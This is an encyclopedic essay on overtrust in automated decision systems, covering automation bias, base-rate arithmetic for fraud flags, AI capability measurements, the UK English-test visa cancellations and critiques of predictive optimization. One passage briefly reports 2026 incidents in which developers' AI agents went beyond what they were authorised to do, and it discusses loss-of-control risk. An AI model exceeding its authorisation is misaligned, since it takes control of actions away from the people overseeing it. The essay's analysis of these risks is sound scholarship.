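# Overtrust in automated decision-making systems

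## What it means to trust an automated decision too much

A person or institution overtrusts an automated decision-making system when they trust it beyond what anyone has shown it can do. A caseworker overtrusts a fraud score when she stops a family's benefit because the score is high, without asking anything further. A government department overtrusts fraud-scoring software when it buys the software on the strength of a sales presentation and runs it on every claimant in the country. Psychologists and engineers did much of the early research on overtrust in cockpits and industrial control rooms. Much the same problem now occurs in welfare offices, hospitals and police forces.

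### The systems and the claims about them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or gives a score or recommendation that a person uses to decide. The simplest kind follows fixed rules written by people, such as refusing a claim if household income is above a certain figure. The rule may misstate the law or the income figure may be out of date, but a person who can read the rule has some chance of finding the mistake. A machine-learned score doesn't come from a rule that a person wrote. A program searches the records of past cases for patterns that went along with some outcome, such as fraud or a return to hospital, and then gives each new case a number meant to express how likely that outcome is. How reliable the number is depends on whether the old records were right and whether the new cases resemble them, and a person can't determine either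 by reading the code.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are even harder to assess. They can summarise a file, suggest a diagnosis or recommend a refusal, and they write fluently on almost any subject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that errors are hard even to count, because an output can be partly correct or concern a question with no agreed answer. They also worry that such a wide range of abilities makes the models look competent in every field, when their performance varies considerably between fields.

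Some of these systems act alone, as when software issues a penalty notice that no official has read. Others are decision aids, which give their output to a person who formally makes the decision. The distinction is less clear in practice. A clerk who has to sign three hundred recommendations by Friday formally decides every case but may not have time to review each one.

Claimed capability is what a vendor, developer or agency says a system can do. Demonstrated competence is how well the system has performed when somebody measured it on the task, population and setting in which people use it. Suppose a hospital tests an alarm for blood poisoning on its own patients and finds that it works. A second hospital, with older patients and different record-keeping, buys the same alarm. The alarm's competence is only a claim at the second hospital until someone there, preferably not the maker, validates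 it by comparing its outputs with what happened to the patients. The second hospital may be trusting the alarm too much even though nobody has lied about what it can do.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They define it as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which means that a person relies on a system when she acts on its output, whether or not she trusts it.

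Trust and reliance usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Operators may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, and people may follow a system they do not much trust. In a simulated flying task that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, students underestimated the reliability of their monitoring aid, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%, yet on average they still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. A survey in which staff express doubts about a system is therefore poor evidence that they resist it.

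Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. They say trust can also have poor resolution or poor specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A manager who feels about equally comfortable with a good tool and a useless one has poor resolution, even if her trust happens to be right for one of them. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and moment rather than to the whole system. A fraud score might detect undeclared wages well and undeclared partners badly, or work well only until the benefit rules change, and an official who trusts the system as a whole will miss both problems.

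Nobody directly observes what a system can really do, so we have to measure trust against what tests have shown. By this standard, a department that deploys an untested system overtrusts it even if the system later turns out to be excellent, because the department had no more reason for its confidence than one whose untested system turned out to be poor.

Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See describe a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.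 Any remedy for one failure risks producing the other, since the easiest way to stop people from following bad advice is to make them ignore advice in general.

Automation bias, a narrower idea than misuse, is the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. A caseworker makes an error of commission by stopping a claimant's payment because a score marks her as a cheat, even though payslips in the same file show that she is not. It is an error of omission if the payslips show an obvious fraud, but no flag appears and the caseworker looks no further. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make the presence of such evidence part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if his instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts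 the instruction.

They also separate a weak form, in which people could easily check the contrary evidence but never do, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The weak form looks like negligence. People may be using the automated cue as a shortcut to save the effort of searching, without any special belief in the machine's authority. The strong form fits better with overtrust, since the person has seen the contrary evidence and given the machine's output more weight. If that is right, telling staff a system's true error rate should help more with the strong form than with the weak one, where the problem is that people don't check the evidence.

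### The person at the screen and the institution behind it

The people who choose an automated system, pay for it, and decide how many cases each reader gets can also trust it too much. In medicine, Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish a doctor who follows an incorrect automated diagnosis from a hospital that installs diagnostic software without adequate procedures for verifying it. Parasuraman and Riley called part of the second kind of failure "abuse", by which they meant that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. They held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

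The two levels do not have to agree. Every caseworker in an office may think the fraud score is nonsense while the department goes on treating it as sound. When decisions are fully automated, there are no caseworkers, so any overtrust is the institution's alone. A caseworker can also trust a score too much without reasoning badly. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. A caseworker may reason the same way about software. She rarely learns how her cases turned out, so she has no track record to go on, but she can assume that a large public body would have checked the score before showing it to her. If nobody did check, her trust is unfounded, but it would be odd to blame her for it.

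An unreasonable workload can also shift responsibility from the operator to the employer. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error caused by such a workload may not count as automation bias at all. If a clerk has three hundred signatures due by Friday, the lack of vigilance is her employer's failure, because the employer has made vigilance impossible while still requiring her to sign.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the person left in charge of an automatic system is so badly placed. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over in an emergency, which needs more skill than routine running, although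 operators' skills have decayed because the machine does the routine running. Another is monitoring, but even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Management also installed the controls because they do the job better than the operator, but asks the operator to check whether they are doing it properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if the computer was brought in because human judgment fell short, the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

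Unlike a chemical plant operator, a welfare caseworker can usually spend an hour on a file or telephone the claimant without risking an accident, if her employer lets her. But the last of Bainbridge's ironies still applies almost unchanged. If a department buys a scoring system to find fraud that staff cannot see, staff cannot tell by reading the files whether it has found any.

### What a flag is worth

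How much should a benefits agency trust a fraud flag from an automated system? Suppose the agency has 10,000 claimants, and 1% of them, or 100 people, are committing fraud. The system flags 95% of the guilty and 5% of the honest. Most people would call that a good system, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 95 | 5 | 100 |
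| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The system flags 590 people, of whom 95 are guilty. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged, is 95 divided by 590, or about 16%. Five flags in every six point at an honest person. The reason is that honest claimants outnumber the guilty by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few who cheat. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of the whole group that is guilty), *s* the share of the guilty that the system catches and *f* the share of the honest that it wrongly flags, then

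positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 10% of claimants were cheating, the same system would have a positive predictive value of about 68%, with no change to the software. A system's performance on one population is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another. The headline accuracy figure is also nearly useless by itself, because when 1% of claimants are cheating, a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them.

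Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) describe the same pattern in warning devices. Even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value because the danger is rare, and operators come to respond slowly or not at all. A caseworker who takes "95% accurate" to mean that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be guilty trusts the flag far too much. A caseworker who starts clearing everyone after five false flags in a row trusts the flags too little, since a flagged claimant is still about sixteen times as likely to be guilty as one picked at random.

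Whether 16% is enough depends on what the agency means to do. Let *B* be the benefit of a right accusation and *C* the cost of a wrong one, in the same units, and count leaving a person alone as zero. If the probability of guilt is *p*, an accusation is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is above zero only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a correct accusation does an amount of good *B*, and a wrong one does four times as much harm. The threshold for accusing someone is then an 80% probability of guilt, but a flagged claimant has only a 16% probability of being guilty. If the agency accuses all 590 flagged people anyway, it gains 95*B* and loses 495 × 4*B*, a net loss of 1,885*B*. To reach 80% with the same catch rate, the system would have to reduce the share of honest claimants it flags from 5% to about 0.24%. Alternatively, a caseworker could raise the probability for a flagged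 claimant to 80% by finding independent evidence that is about 21 times as likely to turn up if she is guilty as if she is honest.

The same flag can be good enough to justify a milder action. If the agency only plans to review the file again, and a wasted review does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the flag's 16% is above that. So the flag justifies reviewing the file but not stopping the money. An official who treats these as the same decision overtrusts the system even if she knows its error rates.

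The rule is only as good as the values that go into it. The agency collects most of *B* while the claimant bears most of *C*, so an agency that counts only its own share of *C* will set its threshold too low. The rule also assumes that enough correct accusations can make up for a wrong one, which not everyone accepts. The caseworker cannot read *p* off her screen, and the agency can estimate it only by finding out who in a fair sample of claimants was really guilty.

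### Two questions about concern

The imaginary fraud system harms people because it is worse than its users believe. Many familiar worries about automated decisions are instead about systems that do their job too well. This raises two independent questions. The first is whether ethicists, journalists, courts and legislators are in fact concerned about what automated systems can do, or about where the systems fall short of what people believe about them. The second is which of these they should be concerned about.

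## The view that concern should follow what systems can do

Many people who work on AI policy think concern about a system should increase with what it can do. Street cameras that can't recognise faces mostly record footage that nobody watches. Once software can pick one person out of a crowd, the police can use the same cameras to follow a journalist across a city, and each improvement in the software makes this cheaper. Similarly, software that writes scam messages or looks for security holes is of little use to criminals until it works well enough to harm their victims.

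*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most official statement of this view. Over 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, but only its "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what those systems can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope because scientists understand the frontier risks least, so policymakers need the most help there, and they don't claim that the other problems matter less. The risks they discuss include manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They note that a system able to write working code can also help people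 write malware, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Timing is a large part of the case. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The best-known figures on how fast AI models are changing come from METR, a nonprofit that tests them and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the length of task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, that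 length would grow about elevenfold at the slower pace and 64-fold at the faster one. Legislators who wait for proof of harm may therefore end up regulating systems that are no longer in use.

People also hand more decisions to a system as it improves. Suppose a benefits agency has 50,000 cases a year and software that gets one case in ten wrong. The agency lets the software decide only 1,000 cases, so the software makes 100 mistakes. A new version gets only one in fifty wrong, so the agency gives it all 50,000 cases, and it makes 1,000 mistakes. Claimants as a whole may still be better off. If caseworkers got one case in twenty wrong, they made 2,450 mistakes on the other 49,000 cases, and the total has fallen from 2,550 to 1,000. But the agency now depends on one program for every case, so if the programmers misread the law, no claimant will get a caseworker who read it correctly.

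### Capability thresholds

Some AI developers have built the same view into their rules. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that particular safeguards will be in place. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes one that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Anthropic will have reached this threshold once help from its own AI doubles the pace of its progress. Before that happens, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to start monitoring everything that goes on inside its AI development.

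In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to check. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought on reading the findings that Anthropic had already reached the threshold.

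A threshold is appealing because a developer can act on it before anyone gets hurt. But it works only if somebody can tell when the developer has reached it, and METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's reasoning about the role of AI from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, much as a caseworker has to assume that somebody checked the fraud score.

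### Whether the fears are premature

A common reply is that people are worrying about abilities AI does not have. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and co-authors considered fears of losing control of AI extremely premature. They also cited a study which found that policymakers often define AI by how human-like it is. The study concluded that this could lead policymakers to neglect issues more grounded in reality. Other critics doubted that persuasion software worked as well as people feared. A 2023 meta-analysis gave them some support, finding that AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average.

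In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people with a record of persuading others. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

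| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

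The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

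In the first three experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, whereas a campaign would struggle to get ordinary voters to chat for 14 minutes. Even so, these experiments make it hard to argue that persuasion software doesn't work.

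The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, conclude that current systems lack the capabilities needed for it, though they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work. This largely supports what Raji and co-authors said about the systems of 2022. In several incidents in 2026, developers' own AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, went beyond what the developers had authorised. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive responded to that year's hacking incidents by calling for a voluntary slowdown. Such incidents fall well short of permanent loss of control, but they make it harder to dismiss planning for it as premature.

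The critics have a better point when they question developers' claims that their own systems are dangerously capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous in cybersecurity that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating and pointed out that a rival model, GPT-5.5, did about as well on a range of tests. A developer that warns about its model's abilities is also claiming that its product is good, so the warning needs as much checking as sales material does.

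### Capable but not dependable

A buyer may know accurately what a system can do without knowing how often it will succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, then use it to find the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the upper edge of the model's range at tasks that take a skilled human roughly 16 hours. METR warns that its tests are unreliable above that length, so 16 hours is best treated as a rough minimum for the 50% figure. Blockchain News, a trade site, gives the 80% figure as three hours and six minutes. Someone who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% would therefore need to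 give it tasks about a fifth as long.

Few agencies would accept one failure in five. METR doesn't publish figures for higher reliability, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The shape of the curve gives a rough idea, however. If *T* is the 50% length and *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*T* / *t*)^β,

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *T* at 16 hours and the 80% length at just over three, β is about 0.84. The same curve would then put the 95% length at about half an hour and the 99% length at about four minutes. Nobody should rely on numbers extrapolated that far, but they suggest how little a record at 50% says about work that has to be right nearly every time.

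Tasks of the same length can also differ in risk, which these percentages don't show. METR tested GPT-5, whose 50% length was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance could rely on the model completely for the first and never for the second. Without that knowledge, she may try it on three tasks from the first group and conclude that she can trust it with the next one.

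Performance in real workplaces varies more than one overall figure suggests. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined aims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing one kind of code. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for an employee.

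A better system can therefore make overtrust worse. An improvement reduces overtrust only if trust rises by less than competence. There is reason to expect trust to rise by more, because we usually assume that a person who can do something hard can also do easier, related things. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. An official who has watched a model solve a problem she could not solve herself is unlikely to check whether it has counted a claimant's children correctly.

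A caseworker also gets less practice at finding errors as they become rarer. Suppose a system gets 10% of cases wrong and she catches nine in ten of those errors, leaving 1% of decisions wrong. Its replacement gets only 2% wrong, but she finds errors so rarely that she starts to skim and catches only three in ten. Now 1.4% of decisions are wrong, although the software makes a fifth as many errors. The persuasion experiments give another reason for concern if the software also explains its recommendations, because a long, confident explanation full of checkable claims may convince her even if the claims are false.

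*Faster, Please!* argued, when the Mythos figures came out, that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A company may avoid overtrust altogether if it tests a model on its own work before relying on it. The risk is greater if it relies on the model's record on other people's tasks instead.

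## The view that concern should start with whether systems work

Other researchers think these debates should first ask whether a system can do its job at all, and only then how much harm a capable system could do. Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst make the fullest case for this in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. One of their examples is Davone Jackson, an American who lost his chance of low-income housing because a tenant-screening product gave him a false arrest record. He and his nine-year-old daughter lived in a small motel room for nearly a year. The problem in his case was that the record was wrong, though ethicists also have good reason to ask whether landlords should hold old arrests against people and whether screening falls hardest on the poor.

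Raji and co-authors use "functionality assumption" to mean the unstated premise that a deployed system works as described. They aren't surprised that vendors make this assumption, but they are surprised by how often critics of AI make it too. People have to weigh the benefits of a working system against its costs, and they may reasonably disagree, but a system that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh, and the vendor should take it off the market.

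### Where critics make the assumption

Fairness researchers often start from the most accurate model possible and ask how much accuracy they must give up to treat groups more equally. Raji and co-authors object that this trade-off makes sense only if the first model was accurate about the right thing. One early technique removes the gap between groups while preserving the order in which the model ranked people. If that ranking was meaningless, the technique only spreads the errors more evenly.

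They find the same premise in work on explanation. Suppose a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had held two fewer credit cards. This explanation can help her argue that the bank made a mistake, whether or not its score predicts who repays. But it can help her become a better borrower only if the score does predict that, and if it doesn't, she would be closing two accounts for no good reason.

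Guidelines on trust are a third example. A review cited by Raji and co-authors found that few AI ethics guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. The guidelines that discussed trust mostly advised increasing people's trust in AI. Following that advice without improving the system produces overtrust. Writers on misuse imagined propagandists using language models to produce perfectly realistic text, but paid less attention to what happens when a company releases a model that gives bad answers.

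Not everyone assumes that these systems work. American regulators' guidance on medical software emphasizes performance, and the EU's draft AI Act included checks before sale. Raji and co-authors picked their examples rather than sampling the literature, so they show that the assumption appears in several fields but not how common it is.

### Four classes of failure

To show that the assumption is often false, Raji and co-authors used a list of over 800 incidents and controversies contributed by journalists. They kept a case if somebody had claimed the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and its failure had caused the reported harm. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case with its cause, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds until they had four classes.

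Some systems are built for impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. More data or better engineering can't make such software work, because there is no plausible connection between a face and a crime. Other tasks are impossible for practical reasons. Software that predicts where crimes will happen needs accurate records of where they happened before, but police only have records of the crimes that people reported or officers went looking for.

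Engineering failures come from how developers design, build or test a system, or from safety features they leave out. The report covers two of these cases in more detail below: an English test in Britain and a benefits formula in Idaho.

Post-deployment failures happen when a system meets conditions its developers hadn't prepared for. For example, Google's search engine used a language model that couldn't reliably handle negation. When someone searched for what to do during a seizure, the search engine returned a list of things not to do.

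A communication failure occurs when people misstate what a product can do. The start-up ScaleFactor, for example, raised money by claiming that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees said that dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

### The English test and the Idaho formula

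In February 2014 the BBC broadcast evidence of organised cheating at two British centres where foreign students took an English test for their visas. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), English speakers took the speaking test in place of the real candidates, and staff read out the answers to multiple-choice papers. The Home Office asked Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that ran the test, to look for other cases. According to the APPG on TOEIC, a group of British parliamentarians that looked into the affair, some 58,000 students had taken the test in the UK since 2011.

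ETS used voice-recognition software to search for stand-ins and had two human listeners check the results. It classed 58% of the tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, and cleared the remaining 3%. These results should have made officials doubt the method. Times Higher Education's *UK 'failed to protect' innocent students in cheating scandal* reports that ETS had never used the software before. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it had nobody with the expertise to validate the results and did not at first ask an outside expert.

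Experts later disagreed widely about the error rate. A review for the National Union of Students said that the software could have been wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's own expert put the margin of error at 1%. If these are shares of the roughly 33,900 tests that ETS called invalid, anywhere from about 340 to about 10,000 results could have been wrong. The Home Office also hadn't looked into some anomalies. For example, thousands of the suspects had low multiple-choice scores, which is odd if they had paid someone to help them pass.

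Meg Hillier, who chaired the House of Commons committee on public spending, complained that the Home Office had relied on the ETS evidence for two years before getting an independent review, according to The PIE News' *Innocent students may have been wrongly removed by UK Home Office*. In March 2016, according to the National Audit Office, courts held that this evidence was "narrowly" sufficient to indicate cheating, so students had to prove their innocence. By March 2019 tribunals had heard 12,500 appeals, and students had won 3,600 of them, only some by disproving the accusation. According to Civil Service World's *Home Office may have deported innocent students after English test scandal*, 2,500 people were forcibly removed from the country.

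Raji and co-authors class this as a design failure because the effort went almost entirely into finding cheats rather than protecting innocent people. They admit they don't know how ETS tuned the software. The case may be a better example of overtrust than of malfunction. The National Audit Office concluded that widespread cheating had clearly taken place, so the software may have caught thousands of real cheats. But nobody had tested it well enough to know, and the courts left the students to deal with that uncertainty.

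There is less doubt that Idaho's system was bad. In 2011 the state tried to build a formula to set how much help people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could get from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Some of them suddenly had their allowances cut drastically. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had worked out the new amounts, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret. A class action followed, and the court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

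The developers built the formula from historical records, but first had to discard two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. This account comes from the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, so it is the claimants' version, though they had seen the formula by then. People could appeal, but the reviewers felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they had to check a system that was supposed to do the job better than they could.

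### Critics who inflate what they attack

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, thinks critics can make overtrust worse. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a vendor's claims at face value but treats them as bad news. Raji and co-authors, who draw on his argument, give the example of disinformation researchers who accepted that recommendation software could control what people buy or how they vote, which is much the same claim that companies selling advertising make to their customers. The product of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for profiling voters, turned out to be "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

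Criti-hype gives vendors free publicity, because calling a product a threat to democracy implies that it is powerful. It also draws attention away from people whom ordinary software already harms. Vinsel developed this point about attention in a 2024 post that the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complains that scholars who say they care about suffering choose to study the newest technology, even if hardly anyone uses it, which can bring them citations, book contracts and grants. Selwyn recognises the temptation from his own field, where he could easily write about emotion-detecting AI in classrooms without checking whether schools have bought any, and they have bought hardly any. Vinsel wants researchers to begin with a known hardship, such as insecure work, and then look for the technology involved in it.

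But it's hard to tell criti-hype from an early warning when the technology is new. Someone who worried in 2018 that software would soon talk people out of their opinions was wrong about Cambridge Analytica, but the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that she was just a few years early. Selwyn accepts that watching for new threats may be valuable, but he doubts that critics can take credit when a product fails to spread, since many of these products were only ever pitches to investors. Vinsel's argument works best as advice about evidence. A critic should check whether a product works, and whether anyone uses it, before writing about what it will do to society.

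### Predicting what a person will do

A weakness of the case-by-case approach is that a vendor can always reply that the next version will be better. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) tries to rule out this reply for one large class of systems. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making a decision about that individual based on the prediction.

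A college that uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades, and admits those with the best predictions, meets all three conditions for predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't, because no machine learning is involved. A model trained to imitate admissions officers doesn't count because it copies past judgments instead of predicting an outcome, and a model that ranks high schools doesn't count because it makes no decision about individuals. The English-test software also falls outside the definition, because ETS was judging something that had already happened.

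Wang and colleagues went through 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and modelling contests and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight that were still in use, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to study. These eight predict child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of school, loan repayment, suicide, medical need, life-insurance risk, and whether people awaiting trial will commit a crime or miss a court date. Developers generally claim that the systems are accurate, fair and efficient. The researchers then checked each system for seven flaws.

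| Flaw | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The model predicts what will happen, not what would help | A student likely to drop out may be planning to move to another city, so extra teaching would do little |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | Developers can only use outcomes that somebody recorded | Courts care about future crime, but the model predicts future arrests |
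| The training data don't match the place of use | Populations differ | Courts nationwide use a risk tool built on a small sample of defendants in Ohio |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Much of what shapes a life is unrecorded or down to chance | A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, a court risk tool with access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Groups differ in how often the outcome occurs | COMPAS had different false-positive rates for different groups |
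| People can't contest the decision | Explanations and appeals cost money | None of the eight systems offered a satisfactory way to do it |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | A measure stops being a good one once people aim for it | Job applicants copy keywords from the advertisement into their CVs |

The third flaw can be severe. In some places that use one popular pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it. As with the fraud flags, a lower base rate alone can make most of a tool's warnings false alarms.

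The fifth flaw is partly mathematical. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% risk go on to do the thing predicted. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated score generally can't have the same false-positive rate in both, unless it predicts perfectly. Developers therefore generally have to choose which of these two kinds of fairness to give up.

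Wang and colleagues say that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", meaning by its developers' own standards. It is less accurate than claimed because it predicts the wrong targets, relies on mismatched data and deals with lives that are hard to predict, and its errors fall unequally, which undermines the claim to fairness. A proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. Developers can address some of the flaws, such as by running experiments to find out which interventions help. But experiments take years and their results may apply only in one place, so the developer can no longer offer the cheap, ready-made product that attracted buyers. The researchers conclude that developers and users should have to justify such a system before deploying it, and they provide a list of questions to help.

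Kleinberg and co-authors argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, where a good forecast is all you need because you can't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they haven't come across any real policy problem like this. Setting a high bail, for example, can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

The researchers report some evidence for each of seven flaws in each of eight systems, or 56 combinations. By their own grading, the evidence is concrete for only 22 of these and partial or circumstantial for the other 34. All seven entries for the life-insurance score are partial. The researchers attribute this largely to secrecy and a lack of published research, and they may be right, but a company's refusal to publish is a reason for suspicion and doesn't show that its product has the flaw.

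The phrase "own terms" also makes the developers' claims sound more absolute than they sometimes are. Upstart, which sells the loan model, claims that the model is more accurate than traditional lending models. That could be true even if the model predicts poorly, because the older models might be worse. The finding that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal-justice expertise weakens the case for the system more than most of the other findings do, because it compares the system with an alternative.

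### Hiring tools and the bias audit

An employer that gets more applications than its staff can read may buy software to score them. American auditors who check these tools for bias mostly apply the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Raji and co-authors observe that these auditors rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool by checking that the people it picks turn out to be better at the job.

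A hiring product can pass a bias audit even if it can't identify who would do the job well. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a program picks 30 of each at random. It passes the audit because the selection rates are equal, though it chose without using any information about the applicants' ability. Now suppose a well-validated skills test selects 30 men and 21 women. The women's selection rate is 70% of the men's, so the test fails the audit. The audit is still useful, because a valid test can discriminate, but passing it is not evidence that the product works.

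Some validity figures exist for HireVue's software, which predicts job performance. Across several industries, when the model compares an employee who did well with one who did badly, it gives the better one the higher score 68% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues point out that "did well" means whatever the employer recorded, such as sales for a sales representative or a year in the job for a flight attendant. A salesperson can sell a lot while being rude to customers and very hard to work with. The training data also come only from people the company had already hired, so the model's accuracy across all applicants is unknown.

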